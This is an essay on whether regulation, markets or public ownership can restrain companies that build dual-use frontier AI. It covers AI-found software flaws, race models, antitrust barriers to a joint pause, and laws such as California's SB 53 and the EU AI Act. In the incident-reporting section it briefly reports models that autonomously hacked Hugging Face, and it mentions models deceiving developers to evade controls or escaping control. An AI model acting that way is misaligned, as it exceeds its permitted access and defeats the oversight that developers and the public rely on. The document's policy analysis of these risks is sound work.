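# Whether public institutions can restrain the commercial development of dual-use AI

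## What dual-use AI is and who builds it

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, and the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, fit that description. They write software and answer medical questions for paying customers, but they can also help an army or a criminal group break into a computer network. Private companies build most of them while competing for customers and investment, so a company that holds back alone may lose business to a rival. Governments have restrained makers of dangerous technology before, with mixed results. Whether they can restrain AI companies is still in dispute.

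A case from October 2026 shows the difficulty. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on nearly 70% of websites. The flaws had been in the code for decades and could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Researchers found them partly with a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) named the model as GPT-5.6 Sol. PHP's developers could then write a fix, and officials from the United States to Japan told companies to install it or consider taking their sites offline. Wikipedia shut down some services until it could install the fix. *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* (Jacobson, 2026) noted urgent warnings from the US National Security Agency, a military intelligence agency that both protects American networks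 and breaks into foreign ones.

A published fix helps defenders, but attackers can also use it to find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) described details leaking online and attempted exploits surging while researchers raced to patch. Exploiting the flaws took a long and intricate chain of steps, which used to give defenders more time. OpenAI itself warned that the abilities that uncovered the flaw could help attackers develop exploits quickly. Within a month, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) relayed Google's observation that state-backed hackers and criminal groups were increasingly adopting generative AI, including systems of several AI agents working together. Google sells both AI models and security services, so it has a stake in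 how people interpret that finding.

### Two meanings of "dual use"

The narrower meaning comes from export control law, which requires companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. The main international reference point is the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries. Under its *Initial Elements* (1996), participating states control everything on two common lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods and technologies. They aim to prevent transfers from building up military capabilities that would undermine international security. Each state still decides which transfers to allow. If one state refuses a licence, another may grant one for an essentially identical deal and need only notify the others, preferably within 30 days.

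The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Comp. of Best Practice Documents* (2018) sets out how member states choose items for the dual-use list. An item must be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. Member states then weigh whether countries outside the arrangement already supply the item, whether members can control its export effectively, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another control regime already covers it. These criteria suit a night-vision tube, because an engineer can state its performance in numbers and a customs officer can stop it at a port.

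The term took on a wider meaning in biology. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites a US rule on pathogen research that treats work as dual-use if it might affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. Work done for good reasons qualifies if it could also do serious harm, even with no military involvement. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, leaned towards this wider meaning. It applied the term to general-purpose models because they might help people make biological weapons, exploit software flaws or deceive the public, and because they might replicate themselves. The European Union's AI Act covers some of the same risks without using the term.

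Here "dual-use" refers to civilian and military uses, except where a particular rule defines it more widely. The choice of definition has less effect on AI than one might expect. The same model could help a thief use the PHP flaws to steal card numbers, which only the wider definition covers, or help a foreign intelligence service use them to enter a defence ministry, which both definitions cover.

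### Why AI is hard to sort into civilian and military

Kot's Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), uses the term "distinguishability" for how easily one state can tell another's civilian applications of a technology from its military ones. Where this is difficult, states tend to assume the worst and compete harder. Kot argues that distinguishability depends on a country's political economy as well as on the technology, particularly on how far private firms answer to the state and how closely civilian and military industry are intertwined. The thesis rests on a single case, US export controls against China, and Kot warns against reading too much into it, but its vocabulary is still useful for discussing AI.

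The civilian and military uses of a general-purpose AI model are probably among the hardest of any technology to tell apart on technical grounds, because the model's use depends on what someone types into it. Checking a hospital's software for weaknesses takes much the same skill as checking an enemy power station's. A developer can block some requests, but doing so does not create a separate civilian model.

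AI models are also hard to control because they are easy to copy. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and CFG's brief contrasts such intangible goods, which people can share almost effortlessly, with the physical chips used to train them. A thief can copy the file, or the developer can publish it as an open-weight model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter the published model, and no authority can recall the copies. Both the Wassenaar lists and the EU's dual-use regulation exempt software that is generally available to the public, so publishing a model may put it beyond their reach. Chips are easier to trace, but authorities must still tell harmless holdings from dangerous ones. Several American universities hold between 100 and 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for academic research, and these are not generally seen as a military threat. The threat depends on how many chips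 an organisation gathers and what it does with them. When CFG wrote its brief, in about 2024, chips had no built-in way for an authority to check this remotely.

Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tested a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, by having it attack software from roughly 7,000 entry points. Testers graded the results in tiers, from simple crashes up to tier 5, in which the attacker gains full control over what the program does next. Two earlier Claude models had each caused a few hundred low-tier crashes and a single crash at tier 3. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten separate targets that had the latest security fixes installed. Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to do this. The ability emerged from general improvements in coding,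 reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws.

A company can gain from describing its product as formidable, so outside evidence counts for more. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, in a field where performance was already rising fast. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* records the sceptics' main point, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. This is evidence against Mythos Preview being uniquely dangerous. It also means that two rival companies had arrived at similar offensive ability in general-purpose products, which gives no reason to think that this ability is easy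 to separate from a model's other skills.

A state can put a machine tool on an export-control list because its maker knows in advance what the tool will do. But a frontier model has to be tested before officials can classify it, and CFG's brief cautions that some risky abilities may come to light only after testing ends.

### Who builds frontier models, and who pays

A handful of companies build these models. The leading ones in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Entering the field is difficult largely because training takes data centres with thousands of specialised chips, so a university with 300 chips is far behind. Some developers rent computing power from larger technology companies, as OpenAI has done from Microsoft under a strategic partnership. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on national control over AI, describes the American pattern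 as extensive private investment alongside concentrated markets for infrastructure. Tran observes that large technology firms supply many of the critical resources, although no democratic process ordinarily authorises the way they govern themselves.

Investors and cloud companies thus put up much of the money and expect to recover it from customers. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview for its partner organisations at $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. The state is one customer among many. Chinese technology firms also invested heavily in frontier models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but in Kot's account the Chinese state promotes, supervises and directs private capital towards its own strategic aims, which makes that capital less independent of the state.

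The US government, by contrast, commissioned the first atomic bombs during the Second World War through the Manhattan Project, an army programme, and paid for them with public money. Companies such as DuPont built and ran plants as contractors, but the government owned the plants and everything they produced. It was also the only possible user. There was no market in atomic bombs, so no supplier had a commercial reason to finish one sooner or sell it more widely.

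Nuclear technology is also dual-use, because several stages in making reactor fuel can feed a weapons programme. But a power station and a bomb are different objects, and both depend on material that is scarce and hard to produce. A frontier model's offensive ability is in the same file as the commercial product, and a private company has already paid to develop it. Governments then have to find out what the company has made. Anthropic said it had been in continuing discussions with US officials about Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities, but such discussions are very different from a state inspecting its own weapon. The US government does have legal powers over such companies, and it used some of them in 2026.

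### What restraint and accountability mean

Restraint can mean that a developer delays a release, limits who has access, withholds a capability, or slows development itself. The history of Mythos Preview includes examples of the first three.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the model on April 7 and said the company did not plan to make it generally available. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) gave early results on May 22. Partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month. In a separate scan of open-source software, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and others who maintain the code, and they had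 patched 75. Anthropic noted that the usual 90-day period for repairs had barely begun and that its count was probably too low, but it also conceded that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

Withholding a capability is more precise, because the developer releases the model but blocks certain uses. Anthropic later described Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a single model, with safeguards that limit Fable 5 in some areas. For work on developing frontier language models, for example, a safeguard sends the task to a different model from the company's Opus line. Cybersecurity is harder to restrict in this way. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes making safeguards both strong and precise as a major challenge, since a rule that stops attackers can easily stop defenders too. By October 2026 the company had settled on three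 tiers of access, for which security professionals could apply.

None of this slowed development. Anthropic then trained and released stronger models, and it argued that the United States and its allies had to keep a decisive lead in AI. It also predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. If that was right, a company that slowed down alone would lose its position, and others would develop the capability anyway. Collective restraint, in which all competitors hold back from a risky step together, would avoid this problem. Much of the disagreement over regulation is about how to achieve collective restraint and whether it is needed.

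Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can obtain the facts and impose consequences. It has three parts. The first is information: the overseer can find out what happened, including what the developer would rather keep quiet. The second is judgement, which takes enough expertise and independence to decide whether the conduct was acceptable. The third is consequences, such as a fine, a dismissal, a lost contract or an order to stop. An arrangement can easily have one part without the others. Tran notes that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them. Tran's own test is whether evidence can reach a body with the authority to require a correction.

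Project Glasswing did better on the first two parts than on the third. Anthropic published figures, though it chose which ones, and the AI Security Institute reached its own judgement. Neither step gave anyone the authority to overrule the company's choice of partners or its timetable, so Anthropic showed restraint without being answerable for it. A state weapons laboratory can be answerable without showing restraint, since it may report to ministers and legislators at every stage and still build whatever they order.

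Three positions differ on where restraint and accountability can come from. Advocates of binding regulation hold that restraint can last only if the rules apply to every competitor, because a company that holds back alone falls behind. Those who prefer markets and voluntary cooperation reply that customers, insurers, courts and shared industry standards already give companies reason to be careful, and that regulators probably know less than the firms they oversee. Supporters of public ownership think both approaches leave too much to the profit motive, and want the state to own or run the development of the most capable systems.

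## Why some hold that only binding rules can restrain companies

The case for binding regulation starts from the argument that a company bears the whole cost of its caution but gets only a small share of the benefit. Suppose a company holds back a finished model for three months to test whether it can break into computer networks. The company loses three months of sales and perhaps some customers for good. If the tests prevent an attack, everyone who runs a website or a hospital benefits, including rivals that gave up nothing. Those rivals have the same incentives, so all the companies may hurry even if each would prefer that nobody did.

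The argument applies even where managers are neither greedy nor reckless, because a director who takes the danger seriously may still conclude that a delay would hand the lead to someone less careful. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. They wrote that no single company was in a position to slow down alone. OpenAI said it had helped shape the wording. Companies have an interest in blaming competition for their haste, so such statements are weak evidence, but the argument can be tested without them.

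### A game with two companies

Two companies each decide whether to be careful or fast, and neither knows what the other will choose. The numbers below are their profits, with company A's first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B is careful, company A earns 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A earns 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. A therefore earns 1 more by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had been careful. A promise to be careful would not help, because each company would still gain 1 by breaking it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

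A regulator can change these payoffs by fining companies for going fast. A company weighs the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Once the expected penalty exceeds 1, being careful earns more whatever the rival does. If the regulator detects a quarter of violations, the fine must therefore be higher than 4. With a fine of 5, the expected penalty is 1.25, so going fast is worth 2.75 against a careful rival and 0.75 against a fast one, while being careful still earns 3 and 1.

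The largest profit anyone can make in this game is 4. If the regulator detects only 5% of violations, the fine has to exceed 20 to deter companies, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. At 80% detection, any fine above 1.25 is enough. A law with very large fines and few inspectors may therefore restrain companies less than one with modest fines and good access to their records. Inspection matters particularly for AI because customers cannot tell from a finished model which tests the developer skipped.

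The game also explains how a company can race and ask for regulation at the same time without being insincere. A rule that binds both companies raises each one's profit from 2 to 3, and nobody pays the fine if everybody obeys. But I chose numbers

 that produce a dilemma, and real companies' payoffs may fall in a different order. Several economists and AI researchers have built models to work out when they would.

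### What formal models of the race add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that chooses 0.7 and wins has a 30% chance of causing one.

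Disaster usually becomes more likely as more teams compete and as they learn more about their own and their rivals' skill. If skill ranges from 0 to 2 and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the formulas give no risk for two teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows only its own skill and 42% if both know each other's as well. With five teams, it is 60% when nobody knows anything and about 67% in the other two cases. Knowledge can add risk because a team that knows it is weak takes more chances to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

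Extra teams can reduce the danger in one case, when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. In general, though, Armstrong and colleagues favoured fewer teams and suggested encouraging groups to merge, which is the opposite of what competition authorities usually want.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much one company's restraint might achieve. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and developing stronger AI. A company that develops stronger AI earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them wipes out what all three stand to gain. In Gan's main example, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates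 machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit disappears.

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. The model therefore shows how much different common rules could reduce the risk if companies race, but not whether they do race. In the model, requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, with no limit on speed, reduces the risk only from 75% to about 54%.

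Other researchers find that the dilemma arises only under some conditions. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) builds on the group's earlier model of a short race, in which the final prize is far larger than any income along the way. Developers can spend money and time on precautions, or skip them and move faster. Those who skip them risk a disaster in which they lose everything they have won.

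If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster as follows:

| Risk of disaster | What is best for the developers together | What they end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Going fast | Going fast |
| 33% to 78% | Being careful | Going fast |
| Above 78% | Being careful | Being careful |

A regulator is needed only in the middle range of risk. In the lower range, an effective penalty on everyone who goes fast makes developers more careful than is good for them, and the regulator may not know the risk until people are already using the technology. In the top range, developers are careful without any rule, but this range disappears as the number of competitors grows.

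The model also leaves out harm to people other than the developer, which is an important omission for dual-use AI. The developer loses its winnings in a disaster, but the calculation of what is best for the group doesn't include anyone else's losses. If criminals had used an AI model to exploit the PHP flaws, website owners would have borne most of the damage. Counting such losses would shrink the range in which haste is good for society, so blanket regulation would do less harm than the model implies.

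Han and colleagues suggest a way around the regulator's ignorance. Developers may choose whether to sign a safety commitment, and only those who sign and then break it face a penalty. At moderate risk, a successful strategy is to sign, then be careful if the other developer also signs, go fast if it refuses, and punish it if it signs and cheats. This reduces unsafe development at moderate risk without slowing useful development when risk is low, but some developers still cheat when punishment is weak or burdensome to carry out. Because signing is voluntary but compliance afterwards is not, the scheme supports enforceable contracts much more than unenforced pledges.

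### Whether companies might slow down without a rule

In the two-company game, each side chooses once, but real companies can watch each other and respond, which gives them a way to discourage cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that can at any time change how fast they develop AI. A safety threshold rises steadily as research and institutions improve. When the leading company's capabilities exceed that threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits.

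If that risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable. The leader moves some distance past the threshold, then pauses until safety work or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. A government might then need only to give each company good reason to expect restraint from the other.

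This is a serious challenge to the claim that *only* binding rules can work, but it depends on the disaster ruining the companies themselves. Losing control of a very powerful system may ruin them. A criminal using a model to shut down a hospital is much less likely to, since the developer could carry on selling. Self-interest therefore seems a better protection against the most extreme dangers than against ordinary misuse.

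Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing becomes harder when companies can hide their progress, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to the Precipice* reaches a seemingly opposite result, that knowledge makes races more dangerous, because its teams choose their safety level once and cannot react later. AI companies release models repeatedly and study their rivals' releases, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably closer to their situation.

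In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race game in which unsafe development was faster. Their choices depended on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The result suggests that restraint may be hardest to get from companies trying to catch up, although the participants were not executives with billions of dollars at stake.

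### Whether care has to cost speed

All these arguments assume that careful companies give something up. Winter and Bullock (2026) dispute this in *Radical Optionality*, arguing that some policies reduce risk with almost no effect on innovation. They want governments to build expertise and gather information now, and to avoid heavy regulation until it is clearly necessary. These measures could help a regulator detect violations later, but they do not remove the dilemma when safety requires a delay.

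A careful company might also earn more because buyers trust it. If that trust adds more than 1 to its earnings in the two-company game, being careful becomes the better choice and no fine is necessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long hoped for something like this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's aim as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Yet he also warns in the essay that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and he calls for slower development.

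Customers are likely to reward AI companies more for reliability and privacy, which affect them directly, than for protecting other people. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official quoted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), suggests judging AI companies as people judge airlines, by whether they avoid crashes. But airline passengers have a strong reason to choose a safe carrier because they are on board when a plane crashes. Someone who buys an AI coding assistant is rarely the victim when a stranger uses the same model to attack a power station.

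Companies' incentives also depend on whether they must take precautions before they can profit. Han and colleagues point out that a vaccine maker must show that its product is safe before it can earn much from it, whereas an AI developer can usually release a model and profit immediately. A vaccine maker that skips trials may finish sooner but have nothing it can sell. Requiring approval before sale therefore changes the race, because the first company with an acceptable product gets the profits.

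### Whether companies could agree a pause themselves

Companies that would all gain from slowing down together might sign a contract to do so, but in the United States antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms (the "rule of reason"), but a few kinds are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a pause could count as one because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

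Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, shows that the legal risk of a joint pause depends on its design. He considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but no company can be sure the others will stop. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact between the companies, although one company's failed test still holds back its competitors. A formal pact carries the greatest risk because a plaintiff would use the features that make it credible, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for leaving, to prove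 an illegal agreement.

A public safety defense may not succeed. An American engineering association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. A court might treat the risk of an AI catastrophe differently, as Felstead accepts, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses to find out.

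In September 2026, four subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, after Amodei called for slower development and the heads of rival companies responded favourably. The subscribers argued that slower progress would make their paid subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They did not object to companies asking the government for regulation. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explained that the plaintiffs relied almost entirely on public statements. They cited Amodei's statement that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The complaint does not settle the law, but it gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious.

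Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law prevents AI companies from working together on safety. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies can do more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Sharing a method for detecting cyberattacks is probably much safer legally than agreeing when to release the next model, but it does less to solve the collective-action problem, which is about speed.

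Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies seeking both regulation and antitrust exemptions. The Trump administration saw the exemption request as leading companies' attempt to protect their position, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unrestrained commercial race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei proposed to slow it down.

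The two-company game shows why this suspicion is reasonable. The table includes only the companies' profits. A safety pact raises each company's profit from 2 to 3, but so could a cartel that delayed better products at its customers' expense. Companies could be equally enthusiastic about either, so an outsider could not use their enthusiasm to tell which one they had formed. Someone would have to check whether the delay reduced a real danger and ended when the danger did.

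An antitrust exemption would let companies make that judgement themselves, whereas a statute could give it to a public authority. A statute would also remove most of the legal problem, because a company that stops work when the law requires it is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Amodei also moved towards legislation in November 2026, with a set of principles that include a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Even a strict limit would bind only companies within the legislature's jurisdiction.

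## The oversight instruments in force and proposed

Congress has not enacted a speed limit of the kind Amodei proposed, and existing laws require much less. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both mainly require companies to publish their precautions and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to test their most capable models and allowing officials to order a model off the European market. In the United States, stronger measures such as compulsory outside review and emergency shutdowns are mostly still proposals.

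### Published frameworks and incident reports

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", meaning those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

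A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased models from theft. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.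 SB 53 therefore does little to govern how the US armed forces use frontier models.

Each company chooses the danger thresholds and precautions in its framework, and the state can fine it for failing to follow them. This resembles Han and colleagues' scheme of enforceable safety commitments. But a company that must make commitments and can write the terms itself has good reason to promise little. Cofone (2026) observes more generally in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers rather than regulators increasingly set the standards for judging their own systems.

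New York's law uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording, although legislators first passed a stricter version in 2025. According to the law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), amendments in March 2026 removed a requirement for a yearly independent audit and a ban on releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

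New York still requires slightly more than California in some respects. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services, paid for by developers, that will have the power to write further rules.

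These penalties are small for the companies that might pay them. California can fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so its maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, or about 17 hours of sales. In the two-company game, a single $1 million fine deters only shortcuts worth less than that, even if the state catches every one. Repeated violations could cost more, and the publicity might hurt more than the fine. Smaller companies that train frontier models must still publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but both states' penalty clauses for these duties cover only large developers.

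California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and New York requires a report within 72 hours. Both states allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model or a loss of control counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. According to a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.

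If a model broke into another company's network and injured nobody, the developer would probably not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls. In a similar incident in 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* called the attack inadvertent and autonomous.

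In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. The next month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI might have violated SB 53 by releasing new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). Bonta then subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

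In November the California Attorney General sued OpenAI. His *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a much older legal claim than anything in SB 53, so the case does not depend on the new law alone. The courts have not yet tested these allegations.

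### Whistleblower protection

Companies choose much of what goes into their published documents, so regulators also need employees who are free to report what is left out. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and, normally, share the reports with directors every quarter.

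The law makes retaliation fairly risky for the company. An employee who sues has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee even without the report. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to the California State Assembly analysis, although contractors may do some of the testing. The list of protected disclosures also doesn't include telling a journalist.

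New York's original law protected whistleblowers who were employees, contractors or company officers, but the 2026 amendments removed that section. The EU's approach is broader because the AI Act extends the Union's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of it.

### Independent evaluation

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and a company could truthfully say that it hardly uses them. Neither California nor New York requires a developer to let an outsider check its work.

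California began to regulate AI auditors in September 2026 with two laws, described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 provides for "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must open by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits it covers. OpenAI supported both bills, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a system, after Connecticut and Virginia.

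These laws seem to specify who may audit a frontier developer without requiring the developer to hire an auditor. Two months later, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), by the Governor of California, still listed mandatory third-party oversight as a new proposal. A state report prepared with four outside experts recommended that California set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

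Anthropic made a similar proposal in June 2026 in its Advanced AI Framework. As its *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises it, each frontier developer would publish regular reports on its overall risk and engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of them. Anthropic also wants governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have enough money and access. But if the developer chooses and pays its reviewer, the reviewer has a reason to keep the client happy. A public body could avoid this by assigning reviewers and paying them from a levy on the industry, much as New York will charge developers for the cost of its new office.

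*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, would place independent examiners inside the companies, as the US government already does at major banks and nuclear power plants. It also cites the Pentagon, which stations staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being made. An examiner on site can see the options that managers reject and the warnings they ignore, which may never reach a published report. However, examiners who work beside the same people for years may start to see problems as the company does.

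### Testing before release

The EU already makes developers test some models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, though it may argue that its model is an exception. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary might, and reduce any risks found. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Makers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as documenting how their models work and summarising the training data.

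These duties began to apply in August 2025, although models on sale before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review, reported that the law delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The delay applies to AI used in sensitive settings, such as screening job applicants, but not to the duties of companies that make general-purpose models.

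The main weakness of the European system is that developers do most of the testing themselves. The Commission can run its own evaluation if a company's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, but this requires skilled staff.

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would give the government responsibility for evaluation from the start. Before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer would have to join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The developer would also have to give the department information on request. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, so a company that sold an unevaluated model for 90 days would owe at least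 $90 million, far more than the maximum penalty for a single violation under either state law.

As introduced, the bill would require companies to take part in the programme in order to release a model, but the model would not have to pass a test. A company whose model did badly could still release it unless another law let officials intervene. Congress has not passed the bill, and pending bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

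### Power to block a release or shut a model down

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. This gives the EU a form of blocking power, but not over copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

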